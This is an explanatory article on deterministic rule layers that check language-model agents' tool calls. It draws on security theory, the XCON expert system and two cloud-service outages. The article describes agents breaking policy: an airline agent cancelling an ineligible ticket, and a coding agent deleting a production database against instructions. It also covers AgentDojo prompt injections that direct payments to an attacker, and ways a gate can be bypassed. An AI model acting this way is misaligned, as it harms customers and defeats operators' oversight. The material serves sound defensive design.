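# Deterministic rule layers around language-model agents: when they help and when they fail

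## What a deterministic rule layer is and what it can check

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a booking system, a payment interface or a command line. Each tool call is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. A deterministic rule layer is software outside the model that checks each call against fixed rules before it runs. "Deterministic" means only that the same inputs always produce the same decision, even if the rule is wrong. The idea comes from operating-system security, and researchers learned much of what they know about its limits decades before language-model agents existed.

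### One call, from proposal to refusal

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a basic economy ticket, bought three days ago without insurance, for a flight that is still going ahead. The airline's policy, which is included in the agent's instructions, allows cancellation only if the ticket is in business class, the airline cancelled the flight, the customer has insurance that covers the reason, or the booking is less than 24 hours old. None of these applies. But the customer keeps pressing, and the model eventually proposes calling `cancel_reservation` with the reservation number as its argument.

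Without a rule layer, the cancellation goes through. A typical booking tool in this setting checks that the reservation exists and then marks it as cancelled. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with emotional customers, reproduces an airline policy that includes a warning to the agent that the booking interface "does not check these" rules. Such a tool is policy-permissive, meaning that it carries out any well-formed call, even one the written policy forbids. Because it returns no error, the agent may well report the job done, and an operator who reads the transcript sees nothing wrong.

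With a rule layer, the call first reaches a gate, a single check that returns allow or block. The gate looks up the reservation, reads the fare class, the booking time, the insurance field and the flight's status, and finds no ground for cancellation. It blocks the call, so the tool never runs. Instead of the tool's result, the agent receives the reason for the refusal, which it can pass on to the customer or use to look for something the policy permits.

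Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate of this kind as a function:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate does not take the conversation as input. A customer's claim that the booking was made this morning may sway the model, but the gate reads the booking time from the database. It also calls no language model and changes no data. If a layer has several gates, they run in a fixed order, and the reason for a refusal comes from the first gate that denies the call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses the same cancellation policy in a logic language. One rule denies the call unless the reservation is in the set that qualifies for cancellation, and another denies it if the customer has already flown part of the trip.

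A gate in front of a tool adds little if the tool already does the checking. For example, if a shop's cancellation tool verifies that an order is still pending, it will return an error on a forbidden request and leave the order alone. A gate would repeat that check and add a second place for mistakes. Reddy and colleagues advise developers to skip the gate in that case, or to put the rule inside the tool.

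Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for a toolkit that governs agents, bars language models from the allow-or-deny decision, even though a second model could read the whole conversation and the policy. The stated reasons are that developers can test fixed rules, auditors can reproduce their verdicts, and the check takes under a millisecond, while a model-based guard adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Microsoft accepts that any reasoning about nuance then has to happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the rules or review what the rules would have blocked.

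### Three requirements from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine but could not stop a legitimate user from writing a hostile program and running it. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed building shared systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

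Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, there is no basis for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the day, failed all three. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

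The requirements apply to agents with little change. The model takes the place of Anderson's untrusted program because nobody can certify in advance what it will propose. An agent that can edit the rule file, or the booking record that the gate reads, can change the verdict. An agent with a second route to the same database can bypass the gate. A few short functions over a booking record are small enough to read through, but the code that fetches the facts for them needs the same scrutiny.

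These conditions matter even when the checking code has been proved correct. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a monitor for tool calls whose decision procedure has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof covers the step from formal policy to verdict. It holds for the deployed system only if every consequential call passes through the monitor and the connecting software accurately reports the state of the environment. It also doesn't establish that the formal policy matches the written one. A language model helped draft the formal policy and people corrected it by hand, but the proof would not reveal a rule they had left out.

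### "Never" and "eventually"

Even a gate that meets all of Anderson's requirements cannot enforce some policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which ones, for any monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what has happened so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

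Schneider treats a run as a sequence of steps and a policy as a test that runs pass or fail, and derives what the test must be like for a monitor to apply it. It has to judge each run on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs. If a partial run fails, every continuation of it must fail as well, because the program might stop right there and the monitor cannot wait to see whether matters come right. And a run that fails must fail at some definite step, or there would be no moment at which to intervene. With *P* for the test, *t* for a finite run, *s* for any run and *s*[..*i*] for its first *i* steps, the last two conditions are:

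- not *P*(*t*) ⇒ for all *s*, not *P*(*ts*)
- not *P*(*s*) ⇒ for some *i*, not *P*(*s*[..*i*])

Policies that satisfy these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens, such as the cancellation of an ineligible booking. "Every eligible customer eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because no partial run can violate it. However long the agent has delayed, it might still pay at the next step. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing, and an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

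The refund rule remains unenforceable even with a deadline. "Pay within seven days" is formally a safety property because it has a definite moment of violation, but a monitor enforces rules by stopping actions, and it cannot stop time from passing. A gate returns a reason where Schneider's monitor halts the program, but Schneider considered that variant and found that it does not change which policies can be enforced.

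A monitor also can't check secrecy directly, but for a different reason. Whether a message leaks a file's contents depends on whether the message would have been different had the file been different, and checking that requires comparing runs. A monitor can instead enforce a cruder rule that implies secrecy, such as "send nothing after reading a file". Schneider draws this rule as a machine with two states. It starts in a state that allows everything and moves to the other as soon as the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending. The rule keeps the file's secrets out of messages, but it also blocks harmless messages after the file is read.

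This substitution is always possible because a stricter rule enforces any looser safety rule that it implies. A monitor that permits nothing, for example, enforces every safety property. Test results showing that no forbidden call got through therefore mean little unless they also show how much useful work the monitor allowed. In one set of attack tests, *LEANGUARD* used a read-only policy, which the paper acknowledges overstates the protection that a policy allowing harmless writes would give.

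Schneider was writing about conventional programs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the same question to tool-using agents and lists four assumptions that hold less well for them. Deciding whether a call breaks the policy may itself require fallible judgement, the call's effects may be irreversible, its arguments can carry unlimited data, and text from strangers can influence what the agent proposes. The first of these matters most in deciding which rules belong in a gate.

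### Rules that the records can settle

"No refunds above 100 dollars" is a state-decidable rule because the refund amount is an argument of the call, so code can compare it with the limit. "Be fair to the customer" is not state-decidable, because no database field records fairness and two sensible people could disagree about the same case.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that fixed, symbolic checks could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements attached to three agent benchmarks, often just by validating a call's arguments. The share may be lower in practice, because a language model wrote one of the three policies and the rules of a real hospital or bank may require more judgement.

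Replacing a vague rule with a precise one makes it easier to enforce, but the precise rule may not cover the same cases. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, compares such pairs. "Prevent hateful speech" needs a trained classifier, which will sometimes err, while a list of forbidden words needs only a lookup. The lookup applies the list consistently, but it lets through a hateful sentence made of ordinary words. Baracaldo sees nothing wrong with using both together, and is more critical of the reverse mistake, "Pretty Please" enforcement. This is when a developer writes a rule into the prompt that software could have enforced exactly, and trusts the model to follow it. Baracaldo's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

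Many rules fall between the two poles, and the difficulty with these is getting the relevant fact into the record. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* turns this into a condition that the user has confirmed. It accepts a confirmation from any earlier point in the relevant messages and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer who agreed to change one booking has also satisfied the condition for another. A person or model must also decide whether "sure, go ahead I guess" counts as a yes, and *LEANGUARD*'s guarantee explicitly excludes that conversion of dialogue into a record of consent. The insurance exception has the same weakness. The database can show that a customer bought insurance, but the only evidence that the customer is ill may be the customer's word.

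Even a simple-looking condition can be hard to define. Schneider points out that "no sending after reading a file" works only if the definition of sending covers every way the program can send a message, including some deep in the system. An agent's tools raise the same difficulty. A rule written only for the refund tool does not cover a travel voucher of equal value issued through another tool.

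### When the layer breaks, and when it refuses wrongly

Gates are programs and sometimes crash, for example when the database times out or a record lacks a field the code expected. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the layer then lets the waiting call through (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed).

Reddy and colleagues designed their airline gates to fail open. If a gate raises an exception, the software logs the error and lets the original call run, so a bug in the gate cannot cause new refusals. That is reasonable in an experiment on simulated bookings, but in front of a payment system it would let anyone who can crash the gate bypass it. A gate that fails closed blocks the call instead, which prevents this bypass but means that one fault in the layer can stop service for every customer. A developer could choose separately for each tool, for example by letting a flight search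 run after a gate error but blocking a refund.

Both settings apply only to failures that the software detects. If a gate reads an outdated price table and returns a verdict without an error, neither setting applies. The gate then lets through calls it should stop, or it produces false blocks, which are refusals of calls that the policy allows.

Even a low false-block rate can produce many false blocks. In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 100 of them forbidden. The gate catches 95 of the forbidden calls but wrongly refuses 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 permitted calls.

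| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forbidden calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted calls | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

A gate that catches 95% of forbidden calls and wrongly refuses only 2% of permitted ones can still be wrong in most of its refusals. If 100 of 10,000 calls are forbidden, the gate refuses 293 calls, and only 95 of those refusals are correct. This share, the gate precision, is 32%. It is low because permitted calls outnumber forbidden ones 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces 198 wrong refusals. If 1,000 of the 10,000 calls were forbidden, the same gate would make 950 correct refusals and 180 wrong ones, and its precision would be 84%. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate with the same catch rate, the gate could refuse only about one permitted call in a thousand.

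Whether 32% precision is tolerable depends on the consequences of the errors. Accepting 198 false blocks to prevent 95 improper refunds may be reasonable if each false block only makes the agent ask the customer one more question, but not if it makes a traveller miss a flight. A deterministic rule also misfires on the same kind of call each time, perhaps on every customer with a particular membership tier, rather than at random. That is hard on those customers, but a single correction may remove most of the false blocks, provided somebody examines the refusals. Developers cannot infer a rule's precision from how sensible it looks. Among the hand-written airline gates that Reddy and colleagues audited, precision ranged from 5% to 100%.

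### Two test environments

To learn whether a rule layer helps, researchers need tasks in which agents break rules and a way to detect the violations. Much of the evidence comes from two public environments.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer-service departments. The agent receives a written policy and tools connected to a database, and a second language model plays the customer from a script. The airline department has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, with six tools that read the database and six that change it. Retail has 115 tasks and telecoms has 114. In telecoms, the simulated customer has tools too and can, for example, switch off a phone's airplane mode. UK Government documentation lists banking as a later addition, in which the agent has to find the policy in a collection of documents.

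The score on the airline tasks depends mainly on whether the database ends in the correct state, and also on whether the agent gave the customer the required information. This makes the tasks well suited to studying gates. In some tasks, the customer tries to get a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the correct outcome is to leave the reservation unchanged. An agent that cancels it fails the task, so a gate that blocks the cancellation can raise the success rate as well as enforce the policy.

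A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, so researchers also report pass^*k*, the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If *c* of *n* recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. Two agents that each succeed on 80% of runs can have very different scores. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 80%. The difference matters considerably to an airline because the second agent's failures are predictable.

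The scores contain some noise unrelated to the agent. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, have known faults such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Later releases corrected labelling errors, so figures from different versions are not comparable. The simulated customers also depart from their instructions. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the older retail conversations they checked and critical errors in 12%, compared with 16% and 6% in their telecoms conversations.

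The customers in τ²-bench may be pushy or misleading, but nobody is trying to hijack the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in an email, a web page or a file and hopes that the agent obeys it on reading. This can work because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal means of telling them apart.

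AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking). Each setting also has its own attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in its setting yields 629 security cases. In banking, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to "send as much money as possible" to another account. AgentDojo checks the outcome with ordinary code rather than a language model, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool a model grader too.

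AgentDojo uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met. The success rates published in 2024 describe models that have long since been replaced, but the environment remains in use. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard before tool execution in AgentDojo and reports both attack success and task utility. The significance of a low attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and they designed the environment so that others could add attacks aimed at a specific defence.

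Injection is also harder for a gate to catch than a forbidden cancellation. The airline gate could check the customer's claim against the booking record. In the banking case, the transfer is well formed, the user has authorised the agent to make payments, and the balance covers the amount. The only problem is that the account number came from the attacker's text rather than from the user or the bill. A gate that checks only the tool name, the arguments and the database cannot detect this.

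## XCON: maintaining thousands of rules at Digital Equipment Corporation

In the 1980s the American computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ran a program, first named R1 and later XCON, with thousands of rules. DEC's staff and academic partners wrote openly about the work of keeping those rules correct. XCON was an expert system, which applied knowledge gathered from human specialists as if-then rules. It contained no language model, and it had to construct an answer, whereas a gate only permits or refuses a call. But DEC kept changing its products, so rules that had been right became wrong, as can also happen to rules about fares, refunds or payment limits.

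### From an order to a buildable computer

DEC let customers choose the components of its VAX computers, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others lacked essential ones. Employees called technical editors checked the orders and wrote assembly instructions. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), written by a DEC employee, describes this step as a bottleneck that the company had repeatedly failed to automate.

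John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on the problem in December 1978. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how R1 took a customer's order, added or substituted parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams showing where each component went. DEC's factories began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

McDermott wrote the first 250 rules from two manuals and conversations with a DEC engineer, and they were enough for simple orders. He then gave R1 harder orders and showed the results to DEC's experts, who pointed out mistakes. Each mistake usually led to several new rules, because discussing it reminded the expert of related situations. Within five months R1 had 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts also could not reliably tell when they had explained everything.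 They swore that they had for two parts of the task, and McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary procedures. They were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

R1 also needed facts about the components, which it read from a separate database. In May 1979 DEC supported 420 components for this type of VAX, and R1 needed eight to ten pieces of information about each. No single source at DEC held all of this information, and compiling the database took about three person-months.

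### How one rule changes when others fire

R1 kept a description of the order and the partly built configuration in its working memory. Each rule listed conditions on this description and actions that would change it. On each cycle, a program called the interpreter found every rule whose conditions held, chose one and carried out its actions. This changed the working memory, so a different set of rules might match on the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 cycles.

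When two rules matched, the interpreter first fired the more specific one, which matched all the items that the other did and at least one more. This let McDermott add exceptions without rewriting the general rule, but it also meant that an old rule's behavior could change without anyone editing it.

In a hypothetical example, one rule matches a disk drive and a cabinet with room for it, and puts the drive in the lowest free space. A developer then adds a rule that also requires a free space at the top of the cabinet, and puts the drive there. The new rule fires first whenever both match, so the old rule no longer places those drives. A third rule that used to put a tape drive in the top space may also stop firing because the space is full. A developer who tests only the new rule would miss both effects.

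McDermott limited such effects by grouping rules according to subtask, such as mounting modules in a box, so that a rule in one group could not fire during another subtask. The groups still depended on one another's results. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, gives an English version of a real XCON rule that places one type of disk drive in a cabinet. The rule has 14 conditions and five actions. One condition requires that no disk space remain unused in any cabinet of another type. Other rules have to fill those spaces first, so changing those rules can delay this one or prevent it from firing.

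Another condition excludes five processor models by name. If DEC had launched a sixth model that needed the same exclusion, the rule would have applied to it until someone added it to the list, and nothing in the rule would have produced an error.

### Fifty test orders, then the factory

Before putting R1 to work, DEC had six experts examine its output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not work out. McDermott and DEC's engineers fixed all 12 easily. Even if each mistake was in a different order, 38 of the 50 configurations (76%) were correct, slightly more than the 75% McDermott had promised.

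DEC then expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right, but from May to December 1980 the factory staff who checked its output filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott concluded that R1 was still very inexperienced after the test because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A good result on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench leaves the same doubt about how an agent will handle unfamiliar cases.

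The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order data, and mistaken reports. If each report concerned one problem, each group accounted for roughly 8% of orders. Wrong or missing rules would then explain the problems in about 16% of orders, and bad component or order data another 16%, so perfect rules would have removed only half of the genuine problems. For a gate that reads a booking database, data errors deserve as much attention as code errors.

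XCON did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of lecture notes, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving DEC $25 million a year. According to the University of Auckland notes, DEC claimed to save about $40 million a year in the cost of mistakes. Neither set of notes shows how DEC arrived at its figure, so the savings are best read as a sign that DEC valued the system. DEC also kept paying for years of maintenance and a rewrite, which suggests the same. XCON also lasted unusually long. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its own system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational.

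### About twelve rules a day

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON, which Bachant worked on for years at DEC, had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 per working day. XCON performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming increasingly hard to change.

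The table shows that the growth was uneven. The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's. The 1983 figure comes from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a retrospective by Bachant and McDermott, and the last figure comes from the Auckland notes.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---:|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | 250 |
| September 1979 (before the 50-order test) | 750 |
| June 1980 (after a rewrite) | 500 |
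| December 1980 | 850 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

The number of rules fell only once, when McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language. The rewrite took four person-months. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was complete, since R1 could move on when nothing more matched. Another 50 became unnecessary because the new language handled component data better. They removed about 150 more by merging duplicates, replacing several narrow rules with general ones, and simplifying the method. The team added 50 rules, half for new abilities and half to replace the two faulty procedures.

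McDermott found during this period that rules were easy to add, and that R1 took on unplanned abilities with almost no change to its existing rules. But adding rules one at a time had also made the collection convoluted and hard for people to follow, and he expected R1 to need further rewrites.

New products caused much of the later change, but R1's users also found that they needed something different from what they had requested. DEC had wanted R1 to add any component missing from an order. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the output less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory built what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftovers as spares, but R1's diagrams included parts that the customer had not yet agreed to buy. About 20% of orders were incomplete, so the developers added about 50 rules and had R1 configure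 these orders a second time, leaving out the components that lacked a necessary part. Testing the original rules against DEC's specification would not have revealed the problem, because they did what DEC had specified.

At first, factory staff reported problems, a DEC engineer corrected the component data, and McDermott fixed the rules on monthly visits. DEC then planned a maintenance group of 12 people: a manager, three people to collect data, five to work on the rules and three to improve how information reached the system. New rule developers needed about three months to become proficient in the language. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over a system of about 1,000 rules. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

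### Two ways of organising the rules

As XCON became harder to maintain, DEC began to rewrite it in a new rule language called RIME. In the original system, the order of work depended partly on which rules matched and which of them was most specific. RIME made the choice of the next step explicit. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999), a review of methods for keeping such systems up to date, explains that RIME treated configuration as a set of problem spaces. Each had possible states, such as a half-filled cabinet, and operators, such as placing a disk, that led from one state to another. The rules held the knowledge needed to select an operator. A developer answered a few questions in RIME's editor, which could then generate a complex executable rule.

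DEC also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise in part of the product range. It was still writing the new version in 1987, so Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it might be easier to maintain without years of experience to draw on. The number of rules kept growing, to over 10,000 the following year, but that does not show whether each change took less work.

AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, which configured telecommunications equipment. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They cite an estimate that 40–50% of DEC's product knowledge changed each year. PROSE kept the statements defining a valid product separate from the program that searched for one, so its developers could change a product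 rule without working out when it would fire relative to the others.

Two rules for one equipment shelf show how this worked. The shelf has seven slots, which hold either circuit packs for telephone lines or packs that monitor signals. With *p* for the number of line packs, *m* for monitoring packs, *l* for lines and *c* for a bundle of common equipment (0 or 1), the rules are:

- *p* ≤ 7 − *m*
- *p* = *l*/28 − *c*

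A customer who wants 224 lines with one common bundle needs 224/28 − 1 = 7 line packs, which fill the shelf. If the customer also asks for two monitoring packs, the first rule allows only five line packs. PROSE reports the conflict and leaves the user to decide what to give up. With 168 lines, the order needs only five line packs and is valid.

PROSE's language, C-Classic, also checked the rules when developers loaded them and flagged contradictory descriptions. Wright and colleagues credit these checks with making frequent changes manageable, though they built the system themselves and give no error counts. The checks could still miss rules that were consistent but wrong. For example, if a new shelf had eight slots and nobody updated the old count of seven, there would be no contradiction to flag.

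Automatic checks of this kind also raise false alarms. Menzies reproduces results for several working expert systems, including DISPLAN, where only 17 of the 59 apparently missing rules that the checks flagged were real errors, as were 20 of the 24 circular chains of reasoning. Someone who understood the system still had to look at each warning.

### Attaching each correction to a case

McDermott had found that experts explained a rule best when looking at a wrong result. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen built a method around that observation. In their ripple-down rules, an expert corrects a faulty rule by adding an exception beneath it instead of editing it. The software stores the case that prompted the exception, known as its cornerstone case.

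In an invented example, an airline's first rule blocks cancellation of any basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. The rule's cornerstone case is an ordinary booking made three days ago. Later, the rule blocks a customer whose flight the airline has cancelled. An employee marks the decision as wrong, and the software lists the differences between this booking and the cornerstone case. The employee picks "flight cancelled by the airline" as the reason, which becomes the condition for an exception that allows cancellation.

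The exception applies only when the first rule matches, so it cannot affect other bookings. The software also rechecks the cornerstone case. If the employee had chosen "the customer has a frequent-flyer number" and the customer in the cornerstone case had one too, the software would have found that the exception reversed an earlier, correct decision. Further exceptions can be added beneath this one in the same way.

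Ripple-down rules have drawbacks. The same exception may have to be added in several places, because each copy works only beneath its own parent rule. The stored cases protect only against the mistakes they expose. When the policy itself changes, a cornerstone case may also record a verdict that is no longer right. If the airline extends its cancellation period to 96 hours, the three-day-old booking should now pass, but a check against the old verdict will treat that as an error. The method is therefore better suited to discovering exceptions to a stable policy than to replacing the policy.

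Even when a subject is stable, the rules about it can need continual correction. Menzies cites an expert system, described by Compton, that always needed one more essential change. He also points out that, whatever the method, the tests and repair instructions for a set of rules are themselves knowledge that goes out of date, so they need maintaining too, perhaps with a further set of tests. He calls this the recursive maintenance problem and says ripple-down rules are the only approach in the literature with an argument that the regress ends.

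### How far the comparison with agents goes

PROSE used the same product knowledge to create configurations and to check customers' own parts lists. Checking removed the need to search for a solution, but a full check still required all the rules about what fitted together. This complicates the argument that a gate should need far fewer rules than R1 because it only checks whether one proposed call is acceptable, while R1 had to place every component and find every missing part.

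A rule layer can also be small because its developer chooses to enforce only a few rules. An airline can check cancellations and refunds against rules and let the model judge which flight best suits a traveller. If such a layer had 20 rules and the same turnover as XCON, it would need ten changes a year, compared with XCON's 3,100. One person could make them alongside other work. But ten changes a year do not justify a maintenance group, so the risk is that nobody is responsible for noticing when a change is due.

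Gates also interact much less than XCON's rules did. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues built change no data, so one gate cannot alter the facts that another reads. A call runs only if every gate allows it, so adding a gate can cause new refusals but cannot lift an old one. But if developers add rules that override a refusal, they need an order of precedence, much as R1 did. Gates can also affect each other through the agent. An agent that cannot cancel a ticket may try to change the flight instead, and a rarely used tool may then need a gate of its own.

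Small size doesn't make errors obvious, either. Menzies describes an experiment in which 59 experienced data-processing professionals hunted for errors in a 63-line program. With unlimited time, they found on average five of the 15. He gives a one-line example as well, a standard equation for population growth:

d*N*/d*T* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*C*)

Here *N* is the population, *T* is time, *C* is the largest population that the environment can support, and *r* is positive in a benign environment and negative in a hostile one. The equation gives sensible results in a benign environment, but with *r* = −0.1, *N* = 200 and *C* = 100, it gives −0.1 × 200 × (1 − 2) = +20, so an overcrowded population in a hostile environment grows. A refund formula could contain the same kind of error without any reader noticing.

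Test cases help if their correct answers come from outside the rules. Menzies warns that experts who work out the expected answers from their own rules may repeat the rules' mistakes. An airline would get better tests from past decisions that staff have reviewed than from answers generated by the gate's code. A language model could now draft both the rules and the tests, though rules extracted by machine have their own defects.

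The largest difference is how people find out that a rule is wrong. DEC staff checked R1's diagrams before technicians built from them, and their reports drove its improvement. An agent's calls usually run without human review, so whether an error gets reported depends on whom it hurts. If an airline extends free cancellation from 24 to 48 hours and nobody updates the gate, customers will complain about the refusals. If it shortens the period to 12 hours, the outdated gate will keep allowing cancellations that the airline no longer permits, and the customers who benefit have no reason to report it.

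## Rule updates that stopped cloud services: Google Cloud and Cloudflare

A faulty XCON rule at DEC spoiled orders one at a time, and factory staff could catch the mistake before anyone built the computer. Large internet services can now apply a changed rule to every request on every server within seconds. Such changes have stopped services around the world at Google Cloud and at Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for other organisations' websites. The software that failed does much the same job as a gate, checking each request against stored rules before another program acts on it, though no language-model agent was involved in these outages.

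### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Customers use Google Cloud's storage, databases and other products by sending requests to its programming interfaces. A program called Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Each region runs its own Service Control, which reads policies from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy changes to all the regional databases almost at once.

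Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for additional quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the release, so the release went smoothly without testing that part.

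At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. When Service Control read it, the new code tried to use data that did not exist (a null pointer error). The code had no handling for this error, so Service Control crashed, and it kept crashing after each restart because the bad policy was still there. Customers began receiving "service unavailable" errors for valid requests. Virtual machines already running were unaffected.

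Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Google had included a "red button" in the release to switch off the new check. It was ready about 25 minutes into the incident, and by 40 minutes it had taken effect everywhere and smaller regions were starting to recover. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they shared. Programs usually avoid this by waiting a random, increasing time between attempts, but Service Control did not. Google had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

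Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, lists the outage as starting at 10:49, ending in every region except us-central1 at 12:48, and ending fully at 13:49, three hours after the start. A few products took longer, and the last recovered at 18:18. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

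Google froze changes to Service Control. It promised to spread global data in steps, with time to check it, and to put every change to critical programs behind a switch that is off by default. Google believes such a switch would have exposed this fault in testing. It also promised better error handling, random delays between restarts, and monitoring that keeps working during a Google Cloud outage.

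Google also promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open. Failing open does little harm for quota checks, since some customers might briefly exceed their limits. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and failing open there could give strangers access to private data. Once the functions are separate, Google can choose whether each one fails open.

### A costly pattern at Cloudflare

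Cloudflare's firewall checks web requests against patterns typical of attacks. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) counts 3,868 rules in the set that Cloudflare manages for its customers, and 476 change requests for those rules in 60 days. That is about 2,900 change requests a year, close to XCON's 3,100 rule changes.

On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a firewall rule against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. The rule was in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall records matches in real traffic but blocks nothing. The firewall still had to check traffic against the rule, which took so much computation that it exhausted every processor core handling web traffic on Cloudflare's network. Visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages, and Cloudflare lost 80% of its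 traffic. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

The rule used a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. Its slow part was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, any text again, an equals sign, and then any text. The first two parts can split the characters before the equals sign in many ways. The firewall's matching engine tried one split, and if the next character was not an equals sign, it went back and tried another.

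Matching `x=x` took 23 steps. With two, three and 20 x's after the equals sign, it took 33, 45 and 555 steps. If *n* is the number of x's after the sign, all four counts fit the formula:

steps = *n*² + 7*n* + 15

By this formula, 1,000 x's would take about a million steps. The engine did not limit the number of steps. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed the firewall's safeguard against excessive processor use during a rewrite meant to make the firewall use less processing power.

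Before releasing the rule, Cloudflare ran a test suite that sent the firewall a large collection of requests and checked that it blocked the attacks and allowed the rest. The new rule passed, but the tests did not measure processor use, so a rule could pass every test and still be too slow to use.

Cloudflare released ordinary software much more cautiously. New code went first to a site that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three locations around the world, and finally to the whole network, which could take hours or days. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new attacks, and its distribution system typically delivered them to every machine in under three seconds. That speed helped in May, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, but the July rule was not an emergency.

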